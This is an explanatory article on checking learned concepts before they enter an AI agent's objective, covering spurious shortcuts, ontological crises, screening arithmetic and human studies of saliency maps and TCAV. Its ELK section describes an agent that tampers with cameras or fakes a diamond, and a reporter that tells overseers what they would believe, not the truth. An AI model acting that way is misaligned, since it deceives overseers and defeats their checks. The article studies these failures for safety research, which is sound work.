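# Human inspection of learned concepts before they enter an AI agent's objective

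## What it means to check a learned concept before an agent optimises for it

Human inspection of learned concepts is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence systems. These systems learn distinctions that no programmer wrote down, and some of those distinctions become part of the goal that training pushes the system towards. Before a distinction enters the goal, people examine it in a picture, a readout or a set of examples and decide whether to allow it. The safeguard's value depends on how often they decide correctly.

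People usually introduce the problem with a story about tanks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells it. In the story, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every photograph of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank from a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

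The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. The network separates tanks from empty forest, NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. It does so by detecting cloud, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The most likely source is a remark from the 1960s. In an email that *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls standing up after a talk in Los Angeles to say that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy one.

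Real classifiers have had this fault. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, cite a detector for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that detected chest drains instead. A chest drain treats pneumothorax, so the detector was no use for finding patients who still needed one. Taylor and colleagues pass on an anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory photographed different kinds of bugs on microscope slides made on different days. A classifier learned to use the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell the bugs apart very accurately.

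A reviewer who has to approve the tank network before anyone uses it could not tell from more photographs taken in the same conditions whether it had learned nationality or brightness, because both would give the same answers. A photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud would expose the fault. Inspecting the inside of the network would also expose it if the reviewer recognised the learned concept as brightness, but they might fail to recognise it.

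### The terms

A *concept* is a distinction that a system has learned to make, such as "near the laptop" or "this claim is false". The system holds it either in its internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output, or in a separate function. A *feature* is one measurable quantity that a model or a reward function uses, and people usually inspect concepts in this form. A *spurious signal*, such as brightness in the tank story, predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

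The *objective* is what the training process or the agent's planning optimises. It may be a reward function, which scores what the agent does, or a loss, which measures error and is minimised instead. It may also be a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgements to score outputs, and whose scores then serve as the reward. An *inspection gate* is a step at which people accept, reject or edit a learned concept before it can influence the objective.

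Reviewers at such a gate have three main tools, and the tank network shows how each could fail them. One is the *saliency map*, or feature attribution, a picture marking which parts of an input most affected the output. If the network had learned to detect a patch of blue sky, the map would highlight the sky and most reviewers would notice the problem. If it had learned to add up the light over the whole frame, the highlighting might be spread diffusely across the image, including the tank, and a reviewer who expects tanks could wrongly conclude that the network was detecting one.

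A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's internal activations. A probe for brightness would have worked very well on the tank network, but somebody would first have had to suspect that the network was using brightness and gather labelled examples of it.

Using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) requires no such suspicion. This network rewrites activations, or embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image), as a few active features from a larger list, so that people can examine and label each feature. The weak point is then the label, which can be wrong. If the photographs that activate a feature most strongly all show Soviet tanks in sunshine, people would naturally label it "Soviet tank", even if it responds to the sunshine.

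All three can leave a reviewer with *illusory understanding*, where the reviewer feels they understand a model but can't predict what it will do. But they can also work. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations of its decisions, almost all the subjects named the snow as the cause, and their trust in the classifier dropped sharply. Snow is about as easy a case as one could choose, because it is visible, has a name and sits in one part of the picture. A later study gave two hundred people image models with several kinds of planted shortcuts.

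### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A check covers a concept only as it stood at the time, which may not be enough. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that an agent's goal refers to things in its *ontology*, its model of what the world contains, and that this model can change. Suppose programmers give an agent that uses classical physics the goal of keeping a region of space at some temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent must resolve it before it can plan at all.

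De Blanc's own remedy was to translate between the models. A function U gives a value to every state in the old model, and a map φ sends each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over several. Applying φ and then U gives every new state a value. To choose φ, de Blanc also defined a map in the opposite direction and adjusted both maps until each model could simulate the other. This meant translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, translating the result back, and comparing it with the direct prediction. He measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

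De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes a corridor has four cells and aims to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. A simple search, run ten times, found a best translation that matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle cell about equally between the old inner cells. The translated goal correctly gave full value to the right-hand end and none to any other cell. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also involves no human inspection, so a person who had approved "the right-hand end" in the old model would have to trust the translation.

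In harder cases, the original definition of a concept doesn't settle what counts as an instance of it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal is to make diamonds, defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others. When the agent discovers that atoms have nuclei, it must decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds, counts as carbon. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a concept in its model, and the same discovery may have made that concept unclear too. According to the entry, such problems are likely to arise well before the agent discovers new physics, whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

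A concept can also become ambiguous when a new dimension starts to matter, even if nothing changes along the old ones. Lines on the ground defined land ownership until aircraft flew over it, and then someone had to decide how high the property went. Courts and legislatures decided by weighing what people wanted from land and from flying. Even careful inspection of the old boundaries could not have revealed the answer, because they didn't specify a height. Similarly, when an agent learns a distinction its overseers never considered, their earlier inspection can't have settled how any concept they approved applies to it.

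The mathematician Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for the general problem, in which features that used to occur together no longer do. He calls the task of extending a concept to such cases, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, *concept extrapolation*. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, use death as an example. For most of history, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so a stopped heart was an adequate definition. A police system trained on that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons because they stop their patients' hearts.

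The person and the machine may hold different concepts from the start. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) examines this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's rewards from what they do. In its grid worlds, the better of two goals can sometimes be reached only through notches. A person who overlooks the notches heads for the worse goal, and a learner that assumes everybody sees them concludes that the person prefers that goal. The paper proposes inferring the reward and how the person understands the world together.

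Taylor and colleagues brought people into the procedure. In the problem they called *inductive ambiguity identification*, a system should detect when its training data fit more than one concept, and ask a person. One existing framework, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses and classifies a case only when they all agree. When they disagree, it returns "don't know" and a person supplies the label. If the set contained both "tank type" and "brightness", a bright picture of an American tank would trigger a question. The framework can guarantee that these questions eventually stop, but only if the set includes a correct hypothesis from the beginning. Efficient methods exist only for simple classes of hypothesis, which do not include neural networks.

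### The gate as a screening test

Whatever instrument it uses, an inspection gate can accept a concept that does not mean what the reviewer thinks it means (a *false acceptance*) or reject a sound one (a *false rejection*). Medical screening has the same two kinds of error, and the same arithmetic applies.

Suppose 20 out of 100 learned concepts are bad. Reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones.

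| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad concepts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Good concepts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The gate has halved the share of bad concepts, from 20% to 10%, but the risk of including a bad one grows with the number of concepts in the objective. If five accepted concepts enter it independently, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Without the gate it would be 67%.

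To cut the chance of at least one bad concept among five accepted from 41% to 5%, with everything else unchanged, reviewers would have to catch about 96% of the bad concepts. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rates, and letting either one reject a concept, lowers that chance to about 21%. The share of bad concepts among those accepted falls to just under 5%, but the reviewers now reject 15 of the 80 good concepts instead of 8. These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same misleading picture, the second may add almost nothing.

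The result also depends on how many concepts were bad before the review. If 50 of the 100 had been bad, the same reviewers would pass 65 concepts, 20 of them bad, and an objective built from five of those 65 would contain at least one bad concept 84% of the time. So an accuracy figure from an experiment does not carry over to a system whose concepts are worse. The reviewers need to know what fraction of the concepts are bad, which nobody knows for a new system.

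### Why ordinary cases are weak evidence

In the arithmetic so far, a bad concept does a fixed amount of harm. An optimiser increases that harm because it searches for the cases that score highest, rather than encountering cases at random.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a learned concept scores 999 in every 1,000 plans at their true value, which is never more than 10. The remaining plan in each 1,000 is worthless but receives a score of 20. A reviewer who checks 100 plans at random has a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and would then reasonably approve the concept. An agent then searches 10,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest score. About ten of the 10,000 will be worthless plans scored at 20, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. The agent therefore almost always picks a worthless plan, so the concept's error rate is close to 100% among the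 plans the agent carries out, compared with 0.1% among ordinary plans.

Not every error grows like this. If the errors were small and evenly scattered, say normally distributed with a tenth of the spread of the true values, about 99% of the winning plan's apparent advantage would be real. Rare, large errors cause the damage, and checking a modest sample of ordinary cases is a poor way for a reviewer to find out which kind a concept has.

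Franklin and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Selecting for a proxy selects for the true goal and also for the difference between the two. To explain why this difference can be so large, Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Taylor and colleagues' own example is a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make screwdrivers. It may make extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper and which it still classifies as screwdrivers.

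Inspection tools face the same optimisation pressure if they become part of the objective. A probe that reads a model accurately can stop doing so once developers train the model against the probe's output.

### Truth and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, raises the most serious objection in principle, which is that better examples and more careful reviewers could not fix the check. The discussion so far has not ruled out that fix.

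"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. A learned predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would judge good. Some of those actions might put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form.

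So the developers add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer truthfully in harder ones. Two different reporters would pass that training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as the answer. When people judge a case correctly, their belief matches the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which one training would produce, but they point out that a single mistake by the human labellers would favour the human simulator, since it would reproduce the mistake.

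A reviewer at an inspection gate would have to decide from examples whether to approve the learned concept "the diamond is safe", but no example the reviewer can judge separates the sound version of that concept from the dangerous one. This is the tank problem again, except that nobody knows how to label the missing photograph.

Much of the report consists of proposed solutions, each followed by a counterexample. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels, since whoever did the tampering knows about it. That defeats a reporter that merely imitates an onlooker, but not one that makes the best possible inference using human concepts, which would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Another idea is to use AI assistants to teach people what the predictor has learned. But finding knowledge by training a network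 may take far less computation than finding it in a form that anyone can explain, in which case the lessons would always lag behind the predictor. If people instead adopted the predictor's model of the world wholesale, that model might not contain the concepts "diamond" or "robber".

Christiano and colleagues then consider having people inspect the model directly. If people examined it closely enough, they might find the right match between its parts and familiar things, and their understanding would "click into place". Every inspection gate depends on some version of this hope. Christiano and colleagues think this might work, but they don't rely on it because they cannot describe how people would know that a match was the right one.

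They also try penalising the bad reporter for its structure. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might exclude it. This works while the predictor is small. As the predictor grows, translating from it becomes more complex, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty eventually favours the human simulator. A penalty on computing time works somewhat better, and they leave it open as a line of research. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists further proposals from a later public contest, including training a sequence of reporters. The judges gave prizes to proposals that they thought survived all the counterexamples listed up to then, which is a lower bar than solving the problem.

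Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can conceive of any situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They do not show that real networks learn human simulators. Their objection hardly applies to a concept like "near the laptop", since anyone can measure the distance. It becomes stronger as an agent's plans become harder for people to verify by other means, and those are the plans for which checking the concept first would matter most.

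### Narrow concepts and separating examples

One reply is to keep the agent close to cases that people have judged. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of somebody who has a rule in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also admits minus one and astronomically large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits much less, and "primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still. A list of the four numbers would be the narrowest, but it would be useless because it would never admit a new case. A conservative concept stays simple while admitting as little as possible. In their screwdriver example, Taylor and colleagues want the system to use a concept like this so that it makes fairly average screwdrivers.

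A narrow concept makes the reviewer's check more useful because it keeps the agent among cases resembling those the reviewer saw, so the reviewer's evidence bears on what the agent will do. In the Arbital entry's example, two burritos can produce the same image although one is poisonous, so the boundary must enclose the causes of the images rather than the images themselves. To respect such a boundary, the agent needs a trustworthy concept of what causes its sensor readings, which the SmartVault argument puts in doubt. Strong optimisation may also find a dangerous case inside a narrow boundary, and a narrow concept rules out good plans along with bad ones. Christiano and colleagues expect that systems that pick plans people cannot understand may prove very effective, and that somebody will then have strong incentives to build them.

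Another reply is to have the system produce examples that separate the candidate meanings. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* observes that a person shown the tank photographs might well ask which category was meant, or sketch a picture that would settle it. But a user's correct answers may not fix the concept if the system asks the wrong questions. A system that has already settled on brightness, and asks only where the boundary lies, might show the user blank fields of medium grey. The user, unaware of what the system is testing, says that these are not tanks, and the system concludes that a tank requires very bright light.

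Armstrong has worked on generating the candidates. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes a set of images in which smiling faces carry the word "happy" and unsmiling faces carry the word "sad". When a system then meets images where the face and word disagree, he says it should produce several possible interpretations of its reward, including one based on the face and another based on the word. He concedes that seeing only two interpretations is a human judgement. Even an image of one zero above another contains hundreds of usable features, including every curve of each digit, and further unlabelled data show which of these features vary separately in practice. A reviewer can therefore choose only among the distinctions that those data reveal.

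When it remains unclear which candidate is right, Armstrong suggests acting conservatively by favouring outcomes that score reasonably well under all of them. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two candidates can agree on the whole past and be exact opposites from then on. Under one, a high bank balance might always be better, while under the other it is better only until some arbitrary date, after which a low balance is better. No compromise between them exists. Armstrong replied that he meant this way of combining candidates as a placeholder, that it does fail for strictly opposed values, and that one should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it.

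Examples that separate the intended concept from a correlated one would have exposed the tank network's mistake, because anybody can label an American tank in sunshine. Such examples help much less when the learned concept tracks what people would believe, since people mislabel the cases where belief and truth differ. Christiano and colleagues find that comparing cases partly helps. Two situations might be almost identical except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. If a reporter mentions the tampering only where it is visible, the comparison exposes the failure, even if each answer looked fine alone. Somebody has to know about the hidden tampering to make that comparison, and the surest way to know is to have put it there. An experimenter who plants a flaw in a model knows the right answer in advance and can count how many reviewers find it.

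## Two hundred people judge image models with planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts and asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying them. Some people saw only the models' predictions, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned one group that shortcuts might be present and did not warn the other. People who were not warned did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people who saw concept scores rejected the models, and only when the shortcut was visible.

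The participants faced the same decision as a reviewer at an inspection gate, although these classifiers were not part of any agent's objective. In the paper's motivating example, an engineer receives a finished network that a hospital is about to use to detect knee arthritis. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays, and the explanations are useful to her only if they lead her to the tag.

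### Planting a shortcut

One set of models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of development, from infancy to post-puberty. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and a third distinguished ten dog breeds. The researchers added a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands. A network can then do well on that class by detecting the added signal and ignoring the bones.

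To check that a network had really taken the shortcut, they defined a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to that class:

spurious score = P(model predicts class j after adding the signal | it did not predict j before)

If the tag changed the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score would be 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Models in between were in neither group, so the reviewers only had to distinguish heavy reliance on a signal from almost none, though many models outside the laboratory probably fall in that middle range.

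### What the explanations compute

The simplest saliency map is the absolute value of the gradient, |∂S/∂x|, where S is the model's score for a class and x is the image. It measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. If S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). In a deep network the gradient tends to look noisy, so *SmoothGrad* averages it over many copies of the image with random noise added (50 in this study). *Integrated Gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives crisp pictures.

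TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, begins with a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. A linear probe learns to tell these images from others at some layer of the network, and its weights form a vector θ that points in the direction of the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for one image, is

sensitivity = ∇S_k(h) · θ

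where h stands for the image's activations at that layer and S_k(h) for the class score they produce. A positive value means that pushing the activations towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones as medical concepts, and the researchers tested the planted signals alongside them. They trained each probe 100 times to guard against a concept scoring high by chance.

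*Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most affected a given prediction. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss ℓ on a test image x_t would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training image x_i:

influence = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It is hard to compute for a deep network, and the estimates can be inaccurate, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler model to imitate each network and ranked the images for the simpler model instead. Strictly speaking, the ranking therefore explains the simpler model, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's.

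### Maps that ignore the model

Saliency maps already had a mixed record. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had tested whether the maps depend on the model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. A map that shows what the network learned should change completely. Plain gradients did change, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however much of the network they randomized.

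Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. Someone looking at the resulting image could easily have missed that the network no longer worked.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned to recognise zeros. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model.

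*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the choice of images. When a photograph contains one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. Guided backpropagation passed when the tests used constructed images that held several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure in the 2018 tests therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the model everywhere, though it does show that a plausible picture is poor evidence that the model is sound.

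### Comparing sound and faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues had built both normal and spurious models, so they could compare the explanations directly. They defined three measures of reliability. The *known-signal* measure is how closely a spurious model's explanation matches an ideal one that marks only the signal, on images that contain it. The *cause-for-concern* measure compares a spurious model's explanations with a normal model's on images without the signal. If the two look alike, a reviewer who has no examples of the shortcut could not detect it from the explanations. The *false-alarm* measure makes the same comparison on images with the signal, and a high value means that the normal model's explanation looks like the spurious model's. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

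For saliency maps they measured likeness with the structural similarity index, on which about 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything over 0.75 high. The results for hand X-rays with the tag were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
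| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it, somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in every row, whether a high score was good or bad, as one would expect of a method that produces much the same map for any model. With the blurred background, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three tasks, so the maps failed even when the reviewer had the right images.

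Adebayo and colleagues read the cause-for-concern values as evidence that maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. But on their own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked rather different. The stronger reason for their conclusion is that a reviewer normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with, and an odd-looking map of a hand doesn't suggest a missing tag.

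*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch added to the training images. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. No map of that photograph could highlight the patch, because the photograph didn't contain it. The researchers found the patch only when they traced the error back to an influential training image and mapped that image.

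TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as wrists and finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, even if the spurious model relied heavily on the tag.

A common check on training-point ranking is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. The share that did rose when the model relied on a shortcut, because images with the tag all came from one class. A reviewer who took a high share as a sign of quality would have trusted the faulty model more.

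### What the 200 people decided

The human study used the dog models. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, ranked training images or, in the control group, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). Fifty-one of them were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The median ratings were:

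| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An asterisk means the paper reports a statistically significant difference between that condition's mean rating and the control group's. Means can differ even when medians are the same.

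People who saw only predictions gave the faulty models a median rating of 4, which would have let them through. All three explanations lowered the median to 3 among people who had not been warned. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating does not stop a faulty model. With training-point ranking, people gave sound and faulty models the same rating.

Among the people who had a warning, the TCAV group gave the faulty models a median rating of 2, the only one in the table that amounts to a rejection. Adebayo and colleagues add that this success was limited to visible signals. Without a warning, TCAV users rated normal models 4 and faulty ones 3; with a warning, they rated them 3 and 2. The gap was one point both times, and the warning seems to have made people harsher towards both kinds of model. Part of what looks like better detection may therefore be general suspicion, which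 would cause false rejections in a real approval process.

The table reports medians on a five-point scale, which are coarse and don't give the fraction of people who would have approved a faulty model, so we can't use it to get a false-acceptance rate for the gate arithmetic. It does show that what a reviewer already suspects can matter as much as the tool.

### Other people, other tasks

Training in data science is not enough to prevent misreading, even among people whose job is to check models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualizations showed.

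Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested people's understanding of a network by asking them to predict its output on new images. Saliency maps helped participants learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little with the predictions. A person can know that a model uses a certain feature without knowing how the model weighs it against the rest of the image.

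In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared heatmaps with a much simpler aid, similar training images. They showed 320 lay people an image with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. On everyday images chosen to include many classifier errors, people who saw only the label and confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Those who also saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 72.6% of the time, and those who saw similar images 76.1%. Another type of heatmap marked the most prominent object in the image without using the classifier. People who saw it scored 72.1%, about the same as those with GradCAM.

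Similar images reduced accuracy on a test set of dog breeds, which lay people find hard to tell apart. Accuracy was 57.2% with similar images and 56.7% with one kind of map, compared with 61.7% with the confidence figure alone. For dog photographs altered to fool the classifier, both kinds of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label. Among machine-learning experts judging everyday images, accuracy was 76.7% with similar images and 68.0% with GradCAM, but the groups had only six and five people.

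Examples help here because people can compare them with the image being classified. If a bird labelled "lorikeet" looks nothing like three real lorikeets, the label is probably wrong. But a person can spot that mistake without learning anything about how the classifier works. This may be why ranked training images did not help the reviewers in the shortcut study, who had to judge the model rather than a label.

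Poor maps could explain these results, so *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested an ideal map drawn by hand-written rules. Participants compared two models meant to detect buses and trains, one of which had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars. For each image, they chose the model more likely to be right. The ideal map highlighted a vehicle when a model detected a bus or train and some other object when it did not, so participants could always find the answer by comparing the two models' maps.

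People who saw the ideal map chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had no explanation. When asked to predict whether blurring part of an image would change the model's prediction, the two groups were right 68.1% and 56.9% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Im and colleagues recruited only 43 people for seven conditions, about six in each, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It is more telling that people whose map showed them the answer still got about a quarter of the model choices wrong. Nobody had told them the rule behind the highlighting, and they interpreted it in widely different ways.

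The maps may also have drawn attention away from simple patterns. In the blurring task, a prediction of "no bus or train" never changed. Of the people without explanations, 83% noticed this, compared with 33% of those with the ideal map and 12.5% of those with real maps. One person with GradCAM maps decided instead that the model relied on streaks of similar colour. But the ideal map made people more likely to mention that one of the models mistook cars for buses, so it improved their descriptions even though it barely improved their choices.

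### Confirming a suspicion

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this and still argue that maps are useful for confirming a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude something similar in the 2022 paper. They advise practitioners who suspect a visible shortcut to make maps for images that contain it and for the class it would point to. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study led by Adebayo, also found that maps could expose a planted background, but again the researchers knew about the flaw in advance.

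A map can confirm a suspicion only if it would look different when the suspicion is wrong. With the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the ideal picture of the tag at 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and at 0.76 for a model that ignored it, so a reviewer looking for the tag would have found it either way. Similarly, people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty models a 3, which did not differ significantly from the control group's rating. The defence holds up better for TCAV, which gave few false alarms and led people who had been warned to reject the models.

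A reviewer who already suspects a particular shortcut may not need an explanation. Anyone who suspects the tag can paste it onto some images and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers computed the spurious score. This also works for the blur, where both maps and TCAV failed. But the reviewer must be able to add the signal without changing anything else, which is easy with a tag on an X-ray and much harder with a concept such as "this claim is false".

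The difficult part is therefore suspecting the shortcut in the first place. One automatic method cuts images into segments and treats clusters of similar segments as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their own images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), subtitled "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", responds to their paper and proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation in that setting. The measure rates the explanations themselves, and an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a computer can extract but a person looking at it would never notice.

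### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has made some progress on generating suspicions. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the stretches of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions, had several audio-language models describe them, and used a language model to pick out the recurring concepts. This produced a short list for people to audit, which exposed, for example, a classifier that used laughter to detect applause. A reviewer can recognise that laughter shouldn't be on the list without having to think of it first. The list would presumably miss a shortcut that the audio-language models can't describe, as may happen with something like the background blur.

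The human studies are harder to interpret. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that the effects of explanations vary with the task and the type of explanation. It also finds that explanations can improve joint performance in some settings and encourage uncritical agreement in others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict classifiers' decisions, including those of a classifier biased on photographs of huskies and wolves. People predicted the decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

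The choice of measure also matters. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated their agreement with statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating is useful to a gate only if the model deserves that trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a related criticism of experiments on misleading explanations. Most of them measured how well people and models did a task together, so a change could come from trust or reliance rather than understanding. They also used images, where people can make up for a bad explanation by looking for themselves.

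Named concepts have done better than maps. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people used concept explanations to infer what text classifiers had answered. They were right 98% of the time on one task and 87% on another, significantly more often than without the explanations. The result is encouraging, but an explanation of a particular answer can give that answer away. Im and colleagues point out that if a map always lit up the top half of the picture when a model detected a bird, people could guess the model's answer perfectly without learning anything about birds or the model.

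The largest of the new studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, or tell two species of sparrow apart. A *concept bottleneck model* detects a handful of named concepts in the input and computes its answer from those alone, so a person can change a concept and see how the answer changes. With birds, people working alone were right 73% of the time, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, and those who could see and change the concepts 83%. The 79% was not significantly different from either of the other two. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion, people who could change the concepts did no better than those who saw only the answer. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts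 without changing them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

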